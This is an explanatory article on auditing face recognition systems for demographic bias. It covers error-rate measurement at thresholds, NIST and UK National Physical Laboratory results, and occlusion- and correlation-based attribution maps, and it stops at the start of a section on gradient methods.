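# Using attribution tools to audit what features face recognition systems rely on

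## How a face recognition system decides, and what an audit asks

Face recognition software compares photographs of faces to estimate whether they show the same person. Phones use it to unlock, border gates use it to check travellers against their passport photographs, and police use it to search mugshot databases. Face classification software instead takes one photograph and assigns it a label such as "female" or "happy". Recognition always involves two images, so the age, sex and skin of two people can affect a single result.

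Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, ran 189 algorithms on 18.27 million photographs for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They found that false matches were often ten to more than a hundred times as common in some demographic groups as in others. They did not try to explain the difference or relate errors to skin tone or any other visible trait. A test that only compares error rates between groups is an outcome audit. Attribution tools, which estimate how much each part of a face image contributed to a score, seem able to explain the difference. Judging whether they can requires some knowledge of how a system turns a photograph into a decision.

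### From photograph to score

A detector first finds the face and marks five points on it: the centres of the eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth. Software then rotates, shifts and rescales the picture to bring those points as close as possible to fixed reference positions, and cuts out a square. It scales height and width by the same factor, so a long face stays long. All the recognition models in the benchmark *Toward Sub-1 kB Identity-Preserving Face Compression* (2026) use the same reference positions on a square of 112 by 112 pixels. *ArcFace* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2018), whose open recipe has become a standard one, used a square of the same size.

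A neural network turns the square into a template, a list of numbers that represents the face in all later comparisons. ArcFace templates have 512 numbers. Developers don't choose what each number means. They train the network to sort photographs by identity, which pulls templates of the same person towards a common direction and pushes those of different people apart. One of the ArcFace training sets holds 5.8 million photographs of 85,000 people. After training, the developers discard the sorting layer and keep the rest of the network, which can produce a template for someone who wasn't in the training photographs. The network can learn to use anything that helps tell the training identities apart, including hairstyles and backdrops as well as facial features.

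The last step compares two templates, usually by the cosine of the angle between them. For templates *a* and *b*,

$$s(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}=\frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

The score is 1 when the two templates point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Their lengths don't affect it. The network and this comparison rule together make up the *matcher*.

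Templates of four numbers are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose two photographs of Ana give the templates *a* = (4, 2, 2, 1) and *b* = (2, 1, 4, −2), and a photograph of Bea gives *c* = (2, −4, 1, 2). Each has length 5. The products of *a* and *b* sum to 8 + 2 + 8 − 2 = 16, so their score is 16/25 = 0.64. For *a* and *c*, the sum is 8 − 8 + 2 + 2 = 4 and the score is 0.16. A system that declares a match at 0.40 or above correctly matches the two photographs of Ana and correctly rejects the match between *a* and *c*.

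In practice, scores for images of the same person vary widely. In *UFPR-PEs*, Diano, Biesseck and colleagues (2026) matched 547,519 video frames of Brazilian politicians to the same politicians' official portraits. About 44% of the frames scored 0.60 or more, mostly clear frontal views. Another 51% scored between 0.30 and 0.60, and the remaining 5%, with faces in profile, blurred or partly covered, scored 0.30 or less. A threshold of 0.60 would therefore reject more than half of these correct pairs. Commercial products often use their own scales. When Britain's National Physical Laboratory (NPL, 2025) tested a system from the vendor Idemia, it used thresholds such as 3052 and 3981. A change of 0.05 in a score may therefore be large for one product and negligible for another.

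### Thresholds and errors

The threshold is the score at or above which the system declares a match. In one-to-one verification, the kind that unlocks a phone, the system compares a new photograph with a single stored one. Testers measure it on two sorts of pair. A genuine pair shows the same person twice and an impostor pair shows two different people. At a threshold *T*, the false match rate (FMR) and the false non-match rate (FNMR) are

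$$\mathrm{FMR}(T)=\frac{\text{impostor pairs scoring } T \text{ or more}}{\text{all impostor pairs}}\qquad \mathrm{FNMR}(T)=\frac{\text{genuine pairs scoring below } T}{\text{all genuine pairs}}$$

Raising the threshold *T* lowers the false match rate (FMR) and raises the false non-match rate. Most operators set one threshold for everybody, which is why Grother and colleagues insist on comparing groups at a fixed threshold. If a tester picks a separate threshold for each group so that all have the same FMR, the results can't show any difference in FMR. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a running table of results, sets each algorithm's threshold to give an overall FMR of 0.00003, or three false matches in every 100,000 impostor pairs.

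In one-to-many search, also called identification, the system compares one photograph with a whole database. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of searches for an absent person that still return a candidate at or above the threshold. Many search systems simply run *N* one-to-one comparisons against a database of *N* people, and for those NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* gives

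$$\mathrm{FPIR}=1-(1-\mathrm{FMR})^{N}\approx N\times \mathrm{FMR}\quad\text{when } N\times\mathrm{FMR}\text{ is small}$$

At an FMR of 0.00003, a database of 1,000 people gives an FPIR of about 3%, and one of 10,000 gives about 26%. A difference between groups that looks negligible when unlocking a phone can therefore regularly produce wrong leads in police searches. The formula fails for a significant minority of products. Some of these adjust their scores so that FPIR stays level as the database grows, and testers can measure their demographic differences only by running searches.

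Police investigators often work with no threshold. The system returns a fixed number of candidates, perhaps 50, and a person looks through them, so every search for someone who isn't in the database produces a false lead and FPIR is 100% for every group. In an example on a slide by Grother, a search returns eight candidates, of whom the best scores 3.142 and the second 2.998. A threshold of 3.0 would leave the reviewer one face to look at instead of eight. Without a threshold, a hairstyle could still move someone from tenth place to first, but FPIR would stay at 100%.

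### What the crop keeps

A matcher receives only the square cropped from the photograph, so the crop limits what an audit can find. In *Frankenstein in the Pipeline*, da Hora (2026) traces a surveillance image from about two million pixel values to a crop of 12,544 pixels, then to 512 numbers, one score and a yes or no. She objects to the crop because it treats body, gesture and company as irrelevant to who someone is, and she argues that no gain in accuracy would fix that. The crop does make an auditor's job easier, because a street sign behind the subject and outside the square can affect the score only if it misleads the detector about where the face is.

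The matcher's input still includes much besides the face. *Gendered Differences in Face Recognition Accuracy* (Albiero and colleagues, 2021) used software to label every pixel of that input, and counted skin, eyebrows, eyes, ears, nose and mouth as face, but not hair or neck. In MORPH, a large collection of mugshots, the face took up 25 to 45% of the image for most women and 45 to 70% for most men, according to the later review *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023). So more than half of a typical woman's input image was hair, neck, clothing or backdrop. *The Gender Gap in Face Recognition Accuracy Is a Hairy Problem* (2022) measured hair in the same collection. The men's images formed two clusters, one with no hair and one with hair covering somewhat under 20% of the image, while the women's ranged far more widely, with some above 50%.

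Developers choose how much hair and background the crop includes. *Searching for Alignment in Face Recognition* (2021) proves that, once the relative positions of the five points are fixed, the layout depends only on the size of the square crop and how far it is shifted up or down. A larger square includes more hair and background, while moving it up includes more hair and less neck. Developers often leave these settings out of their papers. *Eight Years of Face Recognition Research* (2022) tried to reproduce ArcFace but found only the input size in the ArcFace paper, and had to estimate the reference positions from six pictures in the code repository. Input size and framing also vary between systems. FaceNet, an older matcher, takes a square of 160 by 160 pixels.

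*Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın, 2026) tested four thresholds that researchers had copied from paper to paper as giving an FMR of 1%. The FMR was about 1% on properly aligned crops, but rose to between 2.3 and 5.4% on whole photographs shrunk to fit the network without alignment. An auditor who skips the alignment step would therefore misstate the error rates, and would also produce attribution maps for an image that the deployed matcher never receives.

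### Encoding, reliance and the cause of a gap

A matcher *relies* on a feature if changing that feature alone changes its scores. Hair and backdrop reach the network, but they may not affect its scores. To measure reliance, an audit uses a photograph *x*, an edited copy *x′* that differs only in the feature, and a comparison photograph *y*. It computes the score of (*x′*, *y*) minus the score of (*x*, *y*) over many pairs.

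The effect of hair alone is difficult to isolate. *The Gender Gap in Face Recognition Accuracy Is a Hairy Problem* also compared pairs of photographs of white women in which hair filled less than a quarter of one image and more than half of the other. Those pairs scored lower than pairs with similar amounts of hair. The result is consistent with reliance on hair, but the photographs may also have differed in age, lighting or pose. Even a perfect edit would not fully isolate the effect of hair, because longer hair covers the ears and the sides of the face. A drop in the score might come from the added hair or from the skin it hides, and the difference may matter a good deal to an auditor.

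People often confuse reliance with a weaker claim and a stronger one. The weaker claim is that the template *encodes* an attribute, meaning that someone could predict the attribute from the template better than by guessing. The stronger claim is that the matcher's dependence on the attribute *causes a gap* in error rates between groups. Ana's and Bea's templates show how encoding can occur without reliance. Suppose that photographing Ana against a white wall doubles every number in her template, from (4, 2, 2, 1) to (8, 4, 4, 2). Anyone who measures the template's length can now tell the colour of the wall, but her score against *b* is still 32/50 = 0.64, because the cosine does not depend on length. Correlation can also produce encoding without reliance. If the women in a sample mostly have long hair, and the template reflects differences in face shape between women and men, then a simple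 classifier could guess hair length from the template even though editing the hair would not change any number in it.

A system can also rely on a feature without producing a gap in error rates between groups. For example, suppose a matcher with a threshold of 0.40 takes 0.10 off the score of a genuine pair whenever the person's hairstyle differs between the photographs. Without that deduction, 4% of genuine pairs in each sex would score at least 0.40 but below 0.50, and the rest would score higher, so the deduction can cause false non-matches only among that 4%. If hairstyle changes in half of the women's pairs and half of the men's, spread evenly over the scores, both groups have an FNMR of 2% and an outcome audit would show no gap. If it instead changes in half of the women's pairs but only a tenth of the men's, women's FNMR stays at 2% and men's falls to 0.4%. The gap appears only in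 the second case, although the matcher relies on hair in the same way in both.

Whether a feature causes errors also depends on the threshold. Grother and colleagues distinguish differential performance, where two groups have different distributions of scores, from differential outcome, where the groups have different error rates once the operator applies a threshold. A feature may lower thousands of scores from 0.75 to 0.65 without causing any errors at a threshold of 0.40.

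A gap in error rates between groups also does not show that the matcher relies on the trait that distinguishes them. NIST notes that underexposed photographs of dark-skinned people raise false non-matches. Because the camera failed to record detail in these photographs, error rates would vary with skin tone even if lightening or darkening the skin in a well-lit photograph did not change the matcher's scores. A feature may also explain one kind of error but not another. When Albiero and colleagues equalised the amount of visible face in women's and men's images, the women's higher FNMR disappeared in the two MORPH groups, African American and Caucasian, but their higher FMR remained.

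Williford, May and Byrne (2020), in *Explainable Face Recognition*, ask, as a human examiner might, why the system returned a particular candidate and which facial features it used. An auditor has the more specific question of whether attribution can find reliance on skin tone, hairstyle or background that an outcome audit misses. An outcome audit can miss such reliance. For example, the MORPH mugshots have a plain grey backdrop, so a matcher that relied heavily on backgrounds could have much the same error rates on those images as one that ignored them. The difference would appear only after someone installed the system where backgrounds vary.

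## Measuring error rates for each group

An outcome audit has to come before attribution, because an auditor needs to know which errors to explain, for which people and at what threshold. Attribution maps of a thousand correctly rejected pairs would do little to explain why a system keeps confusing Black women with one another. The outcome audit can't show why a matcher makes these errors.

### Groups and pairs

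The choice of groups usually depends on what the records contain. In NIST's 2019 tests, Grother and colleagues had race labels only for mugshots. For visa, immigration and border photographs, they used country of birth and included only 24 countries with relatively little long-distance immigration, where it might reasonably stand in for race. British police use self-defined ethnicity, in which "Asian" covers Indian, Pakistani, Bangladeshi and other Asian backgrounds, while NIST reports East Asia and South Asia separately. British and American error rates for "Asian" faces therefore cover different groups of people.

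Testers need to choose impostor pairs more carefully than genuine ones. If they pair people at random, many pairs will be as different as an old man and a young woman, and almost any matcher can tell them apart. Grother and colleagues cite a study for the US Department of Homeland Security in which pairing people of the same age, sex and race gave a false match rate about a hundred times as high as random pairing did. Matched pairs are also more realistic for many uses, since someone who borrows a passport will probably choose one whose photograph looks like them. NIST pairs only people of the same sex, age group and region of birth for its one-to-one table of false match rates.

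### A test of the British police algorithm

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a test of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5, the software that searches face images in Britain's Police National Database. The 401 subjects came from agencies for actors and extras and, for the under-18s, from the police cadets. Photographers took custody-style pictures of them against a plain grey background, and used phones and cameras to take other pictures indoors and outdoors. The subjects also took selfies. The laboratory put one custody-style picture of each person into a database of about 180,000 real custody photographs from London's Metropolitan Police. These included about 30,000 for each sex in each of three ethnic groups, Asian, Black and White.

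The laboratory used the remaining 3,513 pictures for mated searches, in which the right person is in the database. It could use all 3,914 pictures for non-mated searches, in which it left out the subject's own reference picture, so any candidate above the threshold was a false positive. The true positive identification rate (TPIR) is the share of mated searches that return the right person at or above the threshold.

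With no threshold, the software put the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 mated searches, which leaves almost no room for a difference between groups. The differences appear once there is a threshold:

| Threshold | TPIR, Asian | TPIR, Black | TPIR, White | FPIR, Asian | FPIR, Black | FPIR, White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 97.9% | 86.9% | 91.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 99.2% | 96.8% | 96.9% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
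| 0.80 | 99.4% | 99.2% | 98.7% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 0.04% |
| 0.75 | 100.0% | 99.5% | 99.1% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 2.4% |
| 0.70 | 100.0% | 99.8% | 99.7% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 11.6% |

At a threshold of 0.80, nearly every mated search succeeds for all three groups, and the gap is in false positives. At 0.90 there are no false positives, and the gap is in missed identifications: 13.1% for Black subjects, 8.7% for White and 2.1% for Asian. If police raised the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 so that fewer innocent Black people turned up as leads, the system would more often fail to find Black people who are in the database. An auditor who looked only at false positives at 0.90, or only at missed identifications at 0.80, would report hardly any gap.

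Ratios and differences can also move in opposite directions. When the threshold rises from 0.70 to 0.80, the Black FPIR goes from about 4 times the White rate to almost 140 times, while the difference shrinks from 39 percentage points to 5.5. A Black person whose picture is in the database still faces a higher risk of being falsely matched at 0.70, despite the smaller ratio.

The table also shows why test results are misleading when a tester gives each group its own threshold. To hold FPIR at about 4%, the tester would use a threshold of 0.80 for Asian subjects and one between 0.70 and 0.75 for White subjects. TPIR would be above 99% for both groups, and the results would not show the gap in false positives that remains in the police system.

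Combining the sexes hides differences between Black women and Black men. At a threshold of 0.80, FPIR was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. At 0.90, Black men had the lowest TPIR, at 83.0%, compared with 90.1% for Black women. Black subjects as a whole had more of both errors than White subjects, but most of the false positives were among women, while misses were more common among men. An attribution audit that grouped all errors on Black faces together would therefore mix two problems that may be largely unrelated.

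Asian subjects had more false positives and fewer misses than White subjects, as one would expect if the matcher generally gave higher scores to Asian pairs, whether or not they showed the same person. Black men had few false positives but far more misses than Asian men, which suggests low scores on genuine pairs. An auditor might start by checking the lighting in the photographs of Black men, but would have no particular reason to do so for the Asian false positives. These explanations are guesses based on error rates, and the test was not designed to check them.

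### How much the numbers can bear

The standard error for Black women's 9.9% is 2.6 percentage points, so a 95% interval runs from roughly 5 to 15%. That is wider than the number of searches would suggest. Sixty Black women with about ten pictures each make some 590 searches, and if those were independent the standard error would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.099\times 0.901}{590}}\approx 0.012$$

or 1.2 points. The published figure is about twice as large, presumably because several pictures of one woman tend to fail together. In effect, the 590 searches carry about as much information as 130 independent ones. Adding more photographs of the same people would not help much, and the auditor would do better to recruit more people.

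The White rate of 0.04% is an even less reliable basis for comparison. White subjects account for roughly 1,600 of the non-mated searches, so 0.04% amounts to about one false positive. If there had been five, the rate would have been only about 0.3%, but the Black-to-White ratio would have dropped from almost 140 to about 18. The difference of more than 5 percentage points would barely have changed. It is safe to conclude that Black subjects had many more false positives than White subjects at this threshold, but the ratio is too uncertain to quote as a property of the software.

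For the misses at 0.90, the laboratory reports a p-value of 0.033 for the difference between Black and White subjects. It compared three pairs of ethnic groups and judged a correction for multiple tests unnecessary. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, would require a p-value below 0.017, which the Black–White difference doesn't meet. The differences between each of these groups and Asian subjects would meet it, with p-values below 0.001. The difference between Black men and Black women in the same test has a p-value of 0.051, so a larger sample is needed to test the suggestion that misses fall mainly on men.

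A count of zero also needs careful interpretation. The National Physical Laboratory treats a system as equitable if it produces no false positives at the chosen threshold, as happened at 0.90. When something doesn't happen in *n* independent trials, a common rule of thumb puts the upper 95% limit on its rate at 3/*n*. If errors cluster by person, the relevant *n* for Black women is closer to 60 than to 590, so searches could still go wrong for up to 5% of them. The steep fall in FPIR between 0.80 and 0.85 makes a rate that high very unlikely. Even so, a police force that runs many thousands of searches could see false positives that a test of this size would miss.

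Error rates also include failures that happen before the comparison. The software couldn't extract a template from one selfie of a Black man, and the laboratory scored that as a search with no candidate, so it appears as a miss. Staff also marked the eyes by hand for 28 searches with odd results and re-ran them. By looking at the pictures, the testers found that a small second face in the background had caused the false recognition in some of these searches.

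### Who ends up on the list

In police searches, a false positive mostly harms the person in the database, who may become a suspect, rather than the unknown person in the searched picture. The National Physical Laboratory therefore also estimated who the top-ranked wrong candidates would be, assuming the searches had the same mix of sex and ethnicity as recent arrests. At a threshold of 0.70, White men would make up 29% of these candidates, Asian men 27% and Black women 9%. In the arrest figures, White men are 69% of the people in the six groups, Asian men 7% and Black women 1%.

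Some of that imbalance comes from the test database, which holds equal numbers from each group and so contains many more Asian men who could be wrongly matched than a typical sample of arrested people would. Even with no threshold, Asian men would make up 19% of the top candidates. The mix of searches also has a large effect. With equal numbers of searches for each group, Black women would make up 37% of the top candidates at a threshold of 0.70, instead of 9%. The laboratory notes that this mix can matter more than the algorithm. An audit of a particular police force would need that force's own searches and database to calculate these shares correctly.

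### What NIST finds across algorithms

The British test covers one product, while Grother and colleagues tested 189 algorithms. They found that false positive rates varied much more between groups than false negative rates, which usually varied by a factor of less than three. False positives were most common for people born in West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common for those born in Eastern Europe, but some algorithms from China had low false positive rates on East Asian faces. Women had two to five times as many false positives as men, and the very young and very old had more than the middle-aged.

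Current products still have gaps of this kind. Singal (2026), in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, reported in September that NIST's latest one-to-one results had new leaders but much the same demographic problem. Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, a set of slides from June, gives figures for the algorithm innovatrics_011 on men aged 20 to 35. Using the same threshold for everyone, it falsely matched about 1 in 24,000 pairs of men born in Poland, 1 in 1,600 born in Vietnam and 1 in 1,550 born in Ghana. The rate for Ghana is more than 15 times that for Poland. The rate for pairs with one man from each of those two countries was about one in a million or lower, so a test that mixed countries freely would have made the matcher look far better than it is for either group.

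Measuring rates this low requires very large tests. To observe about 100 false matches at a rate of 1 in 24,000, a tester needs 2.4 million pairs. A group of *n* people makes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so it would take about 2,200 people, each compared with everyone else in the group, to produce that many. The British test had between 45 and 86 people in each of its six main groups, so it could not have measured one-to-one rates this low from its volunteers alone.

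One-to-many results are harder to interpret because they also depend on who is in the database. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, gives examples in which the false positive identification rate (FPIR) is about 200 times as high for East Asian women as for European women, and about 19 times as high for West African women. The test database contains 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 East European women and 10,675 West African women. A search for an East Asian woman has more chances to produce a false match simply because the database contains more East Asian women.

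For products that run a search as a series of one-to-one comparisons, dividing FPIR by group size gives a rough correction. This assumes that most false positives involve someone from the same group and that the groups have similar numbers of pictures per person. East Asian women outnumber East European women 3.4 to 1, so after the correction their false positive rate is about 60 times that of East European women. The ratio of West African to East European women is 0.38 to 1, so the correction raises the West African rate from 19 to about 50 times the East European rate. The East Asian and West African rates per comparison are therefore similar, although the raw figures differ tenfold.

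Not every product behaves this way. NIST also highlights an example in which FPIR is no more than three times that of East European women. In 2019, Grother and colleagues could not detect a difference in false positives for some search algorithms, including ones from Idemia and NEC.

NIST condenses such results into summary measures. One of them divides the worst group's error rate by the geometric mean of all the groups' rates:

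$$\frac{\max_i x_i}{(x_1 x_2\cdots x_n)^{1/n}}$$

For the three ethnic groups in the British test, the measure is 5.7 at a threshold of 0.80 and 1.7 at 0.70. It changes less between these thresholds than the ratio of the worst group's error rate to the best group's, which falls from about 140 to 4.4. But if any group has no errors, as happens at 0.85, the geometric mean is zero and the measure is undefined. A summary figure is useful for ranking products, but an auditor still needs each group's error rate.

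NIST's one-to-one demographics page has separate tables for false matches and false non-matches, based on different photographs and thresholds. For false matches, NIST compares high-quality portraits at a threshold that gives an overall false match rate (FMR) of 0.00003. For false non-matches, it compares airport entry photographs with portraits at a stricter threshold that gives an FMR of 0.00001. Each choice makes sense on its own, but the two tables together don't describe any single system in operation. The 2019 report recommended giving both error rates for each group at the same threshold, and a local audit should do that.

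### NIST's explanations

NIST explains the two errors differently. False positives occur mainly because two faces are anatomically similar, even in excellent photographs. False positive rates differ between groups when an algorithm's scores for one group are shifted relative to another's, which can happen if the training photographs include too few people from that group. The low false positive rates of some Chinese algorithms on East Asian faces fit this account, assuming their developers trained them on more East Asian faces.

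False negatives depend much more on the photograph. NIST mentions underexposure of dark skin, overexposure of fair skin, and cameras not adjusted for very tall or very short people, whose faces then appear at an angle. The 2019 results offer some support for this. Black people had the lowest false negative rates in mugshots, which police take with a standard setup, but in the lower-quality border photographs, people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had higher rates than others. That reversal is hard to explain by anything constant in how the matcher processes Black faces.

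Grother and colleagues warn that the mugshot result might instead reflect how much time had passed between the two photographs, because ageing strongly affects false negatives. Grother reports that, in searches of a database of 1.6 million, a 2024 algorithm from Clearview AI missed 15.5% of women and 22.3% of men whose stored photograph was taken ten years earlier, in their early teens. If the typical gap between photographs differs by race, that alone could produce different false negative rates.

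Grother and colleagues did not analyze cause and effect in their 2019 study. They expected that a proper model would need more information about each photograph than they had, and noted that software for estimating skin tone might work better for some groups than for others. For future work they suggested mixed-effects models, a kind of regression that can account for both the person (age, sex, race) and the image (brightness, contrast, blur). NIST's explanations are informed and plausible, but they are about algorithms in general, and an auditor can't assume that they hold for the particular matcher under audit.

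### Why Gender Shades is not a test of recognition

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), the best-known study of bias in face software, tested commercial products that label a face as female or male, and found that they did worst on darker-skinned women. It did not test recognition, but Grother and colleagues complain that people have widely cited it and a similar study as evidence against face recognition.

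Classification and recognition can fail independently. A classifier may label Ana "male" while a matcher still scores her two photographs at 0.64 and rejects Bea. A classifier could also label every Black woman in a database correctly while a matcher kept confusing them with one another, because the label "female" doesn't distinguish one woman from another.

*Gender Shades* gave people good reason to test recognition systems on the same groups. The direct evidence comes from tests like the British one, where Black women had the highest false positive rate at a match threshold of 0.80. The paper's practice of combining sex with skin type, instead of reporting each separately, also applies to recognition tests. Without it, the British test's average of 5.5% for Black subjects would have hidden the difference between 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men.

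### Error rates by hairstyle, make-up and other attributes

An outcome audit can also compare groups that are not demographic, such as photographs with and without a fringe, glasses or lipstick, if the photographs are labelled for those attributes. *A Comprehensive Study on Face Recognition Biases Beyond Demographics* (Terhörst et al., 2021) did this for 47 attributes and two matchers, using control groups to judge whether a difference might come merely from unbalanced test data. Many attributes not directly related to demographics strongly affected accuracy, including accessories, hairstyles, hair colours and face shapes.

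In *Explaining Bias in Deep Face Recognition via Image Characteristics*, Atzori, Fenu and Marras (2022) compared ten matchers across six groups defined by gender and ethnicity. They found that facial hair, make-up, accessories, head position and image distortion were also related to differences in accuracy. Some trends that appeared when they considered one attribute at a time vanished or reversed when they combined several.

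A difference in error rates between two groups can vanish when the results are also split by another factor. Suppose that a matcher wrongly rejects 6% of genuine pairs in which the person wears heavy make-up in only one picture, and 1% of all other genuine pairs, for women and men alike. If 40% of the women's pairs and 2% of the men's are of the first kind, women's FNMR is 0.4 × 6% + 0.6 × 1% = 3.0% and men's is 1.1%. Splitting the results by sex alone suggests that the matcher is worse at recognising women, but splitting them by make-up as well shows no difference between the sexes.

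An auditor can do this analysis with a spreadsheet of scores and labels, so an attribution map is useful only if it shows something the spreadsheet can't. If error rates have already linked make-up to false non-matches, a map that highlights the lips and eyes adds little.

Splitting results by label only works for labels someone has thought of, and no list of 47 attributes includes everything in a crop. It also needs enough pairs in every combination of attributes. Ten yes-or-no attributes make 1,024 combinations, more than twice the number of people in the British test. Nor can it separate features that always occur together. If people in the test photographs wear heavy make-up mainly at evening events, the 6% might come from dim lighting, and splitting by make-up alone would not reveal it. An attribution map works on a single pair of photographs and needs no labels, so it could in principle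 point to a feature that nobody had listed, or help to explain one disputed match.

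## Making an attribution map for a face comparison

Most attribution tools were developed for classifiers. A classifier gives a photograph a probability for each of its labels, so if hiding part of a picture of a dog lowers the probability of "dog", the drop can be attributed to that part. A matcher has no labels after training, so it has no such probability. *An Explainable Model-Agnostic Algorithm for CNN-based Biometrics Verification* (Alonso-Fernandez, Hernandez-Diaz and colleagues, 2023) adapts LIME, a popular classifier tool, by replacing the class probability with the cosine similarity between templates. LIME fits a simple model to how the output changes as parts of the image change. Most other methods for faces make a similar substitution.

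A face comparison score depends on two photographs, so a map of Ana's face always reflects a comparison with another photograph and can look quite different when that photograph changes. A scar may be Ana's most distinctive feature without explaining why she matched Bea, who has no scar.

*Towards Visual Saliency Explanations of Face Verification* (Lu, Xu and Ebrahimi) therefore calls for two maps of each photograph. A similarity map marks the regions that support a match, and a dissimilarity map marks the regions that count against it. Williford and colleagues had used three photographs to find regions of a face that raise its similarity to a picture of the same person while lowering its similarity to a picture of someone else. Lu and colleagues object that a face recognition system decides on each pair separately, without a third photograph. Their two-photograph method is better suited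 to auditing false matches, because the auditor has to explain one score for two particular people.

### Hiding parts of the face

The most direct way to find out whether a region matters is to cover it and run the matcher again. Knoche and Rigoll (2022), in *Explainable Model-Agnostic Similarity and Confidence in Face Verification*, do this systematically, with a method that later papers call xFace. They slide a black square over the aligned crop in steps of five pixels and compute a new score at each position. The map is

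$$S=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(s-s_i)\,M_i$$

where *s* is the original score, *s<sub>i</sub>* is the score with the square in position *i*, and *M<sub>i</sub>* is a mask that equals 1 under the square and 0 elsewhere. A positive value means that covering the region lowered the score, so the region supports a match. Knoche and Rigoll repeat this with squares 7, 14 and 28 pixels wide, divide each map by the area of its square, average the three, and then blur and rescale the result.

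For example, suppose that a new photograph of Bea scores 0.43 against Ana's. The threshold is 0.40, so the system wrongly declares a match. An auditor divides Bea's crop into nine squares and covers them one at a time, which gives these scores:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| **Middle** | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| **Bottom** | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.42 |

The top centre square, which holds Bea's fringe and forehead, gets a credit of 0.43 − 0.36 = 0.07. It is the only square that lowers the pair's similarity score below the threshold when covered. The centre square, which holds the nose, gets −0.02 because covering it raises the score.

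We can't conclude from the scores that Bea's fringe caused the false match, because covering that square removes hair of a certain colour and cut, a strip of forehead skin and the light falling on both, all at once. The credits also don't divide up the score, since they add up to 0.11, not 0.43. Covering one square at a time also misses features that can stand in for each other. If covering both eyes together lowered the score to 0.30, the eyes would clearly matter a lot, yet each gets a credit of only 0.02 because the other eye supplies much the same information.

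Knoche and Rigoll tried three versions of this method. The first covers part of only one photograph, as in this example. The second covers the same place in both photographs and produces a single map for the pair. It works best when both people face the camera, so that a nose is compared with a nose. The third places a square on each photograph independently and averages over all positions of the second square.

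A black square placed over part of a face might itself look like a feature, such as a dark fringe on the forehead or sunglasses over the eyes. Knoche and Rigoll found that the square's size strongly affected the map. Its colour also mattered, with black giving the weakest maps, but its shape made little difference. Zhang and Günther (2026) point out in *FAME* that black squares and noise add sharp edges, which a network may treat as features. Blurring a region avoids these edges but may not remove the information, because modern networks are robust to blur.

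Knoche and Rigoll's maps tended to show the forehead as similar even when the photographs were of different people, which the researchers attributed to a lack of information there. An auditor who got the result for Bea should therefore check whether the top centre square gets high credit in most impostor pairs before concluding anything about her fringe.

CorrRISE, the method that Lu and colleagues propose, covers several places at once. It generates 500 random masks, each with ten squares of 30 by 30 pixels, applies them to one of the two photographs, and records the 500 scores. The other photograph stays uncovered, because a matcher may declare a match between two unrelated faces if both are masked. For each pixel, CorrRISE then computes the correlation between the mask's value there and the score. In their first paper Lu and colleagues filled the squares with random values, but they report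 in an extended version, Lu, Xu and Ebrahimi (2024), in *Towards A Comprehensive Visual Saliency Explanation Framework for AI-based Face Recognition Systems*, that plain black squares worked best. With black squares, the correlation for a pixel is equivalent to

$$r=\frac{\bar{s}_{\text{visible}}-\bar{s}_{\text{hidden}}}{\sigma}\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

where the two averages are the mean scores with the pixel visible and hidden, σ is the standard deviation of all 500 scores, and *p* is the share of masks that leave the pixel visible. Suppose that half of the masks leave Bea's fringe visible, that scores average 0.30 with it and 0.24 without it, and that σ is 0.06. The correlation is then 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. Pixels with positive correlations go into the similarity map and those with negative ones into the dissimilarity map.

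Random masks sometimes cover both eyes together, so they can pick up some effects that the one-at-a-time method misses. But a correlation doesn't measure the size of an effect. If every change in the score were ten times smaller, σ would shrink too, and the fringe would still get 0.5. A bright region on a CorrRISE map may therefore have too small an effect to move the pair across the threshold, so an auditor needs to look at the 500 scores as well as the map.

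Chance correlations are another problem. With 500 masks, the correlation for a pixel with no influence will still typically differ from zero by about 1/√500, or 0.045, and the method assigns the pixel to one map or the other. This may partly explain why Zhang and Günther found that CorrRISE's dissimilarity maps often highlighted the background.

Both methods are also weakest near the edges of the crop, where much of the hair and background is. In xFace, the 28-pixel square covers a pixel in the middle in at least 25 of its positions, and the top left pixel in only one. The published formula divides by the total number of positions, not by the number that cover the pixel, so the map would fade towards the edges even if every region mattered equally. In CorrRISE, if the random squares always fall wholly inside the crop, they hide a central pixel in about three-quarters of the masks and a corner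 pixel, on average, in fewer than one of the 500. An auditor interested in hair or background could fix both problems fairly easily, by dividing by the number of positions that cover each pixel in xFace and letting the squares extend past the edge in CorrRISE.

Masking is also easy to apply to searches. The extended CorrRISE paper treats a search as a series of one-to-one comparisons and makes a separate map for each of the top five candidates. An investigator could use these maps to see whether the first candidate ranks above the second because of a different region of the face, although the problem with effect size applies here too.

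### Sending the score back to the pixels

Someone who has the network's weights can calculate how the score responds to every pixel without covering any part of the image. The gradient of the score gives, for each pixel, the rate at which the score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. Software calculates the gradient by working backwards from the score through each layer of the network. Developers also use this procedure, called backpropagation, to train networks.

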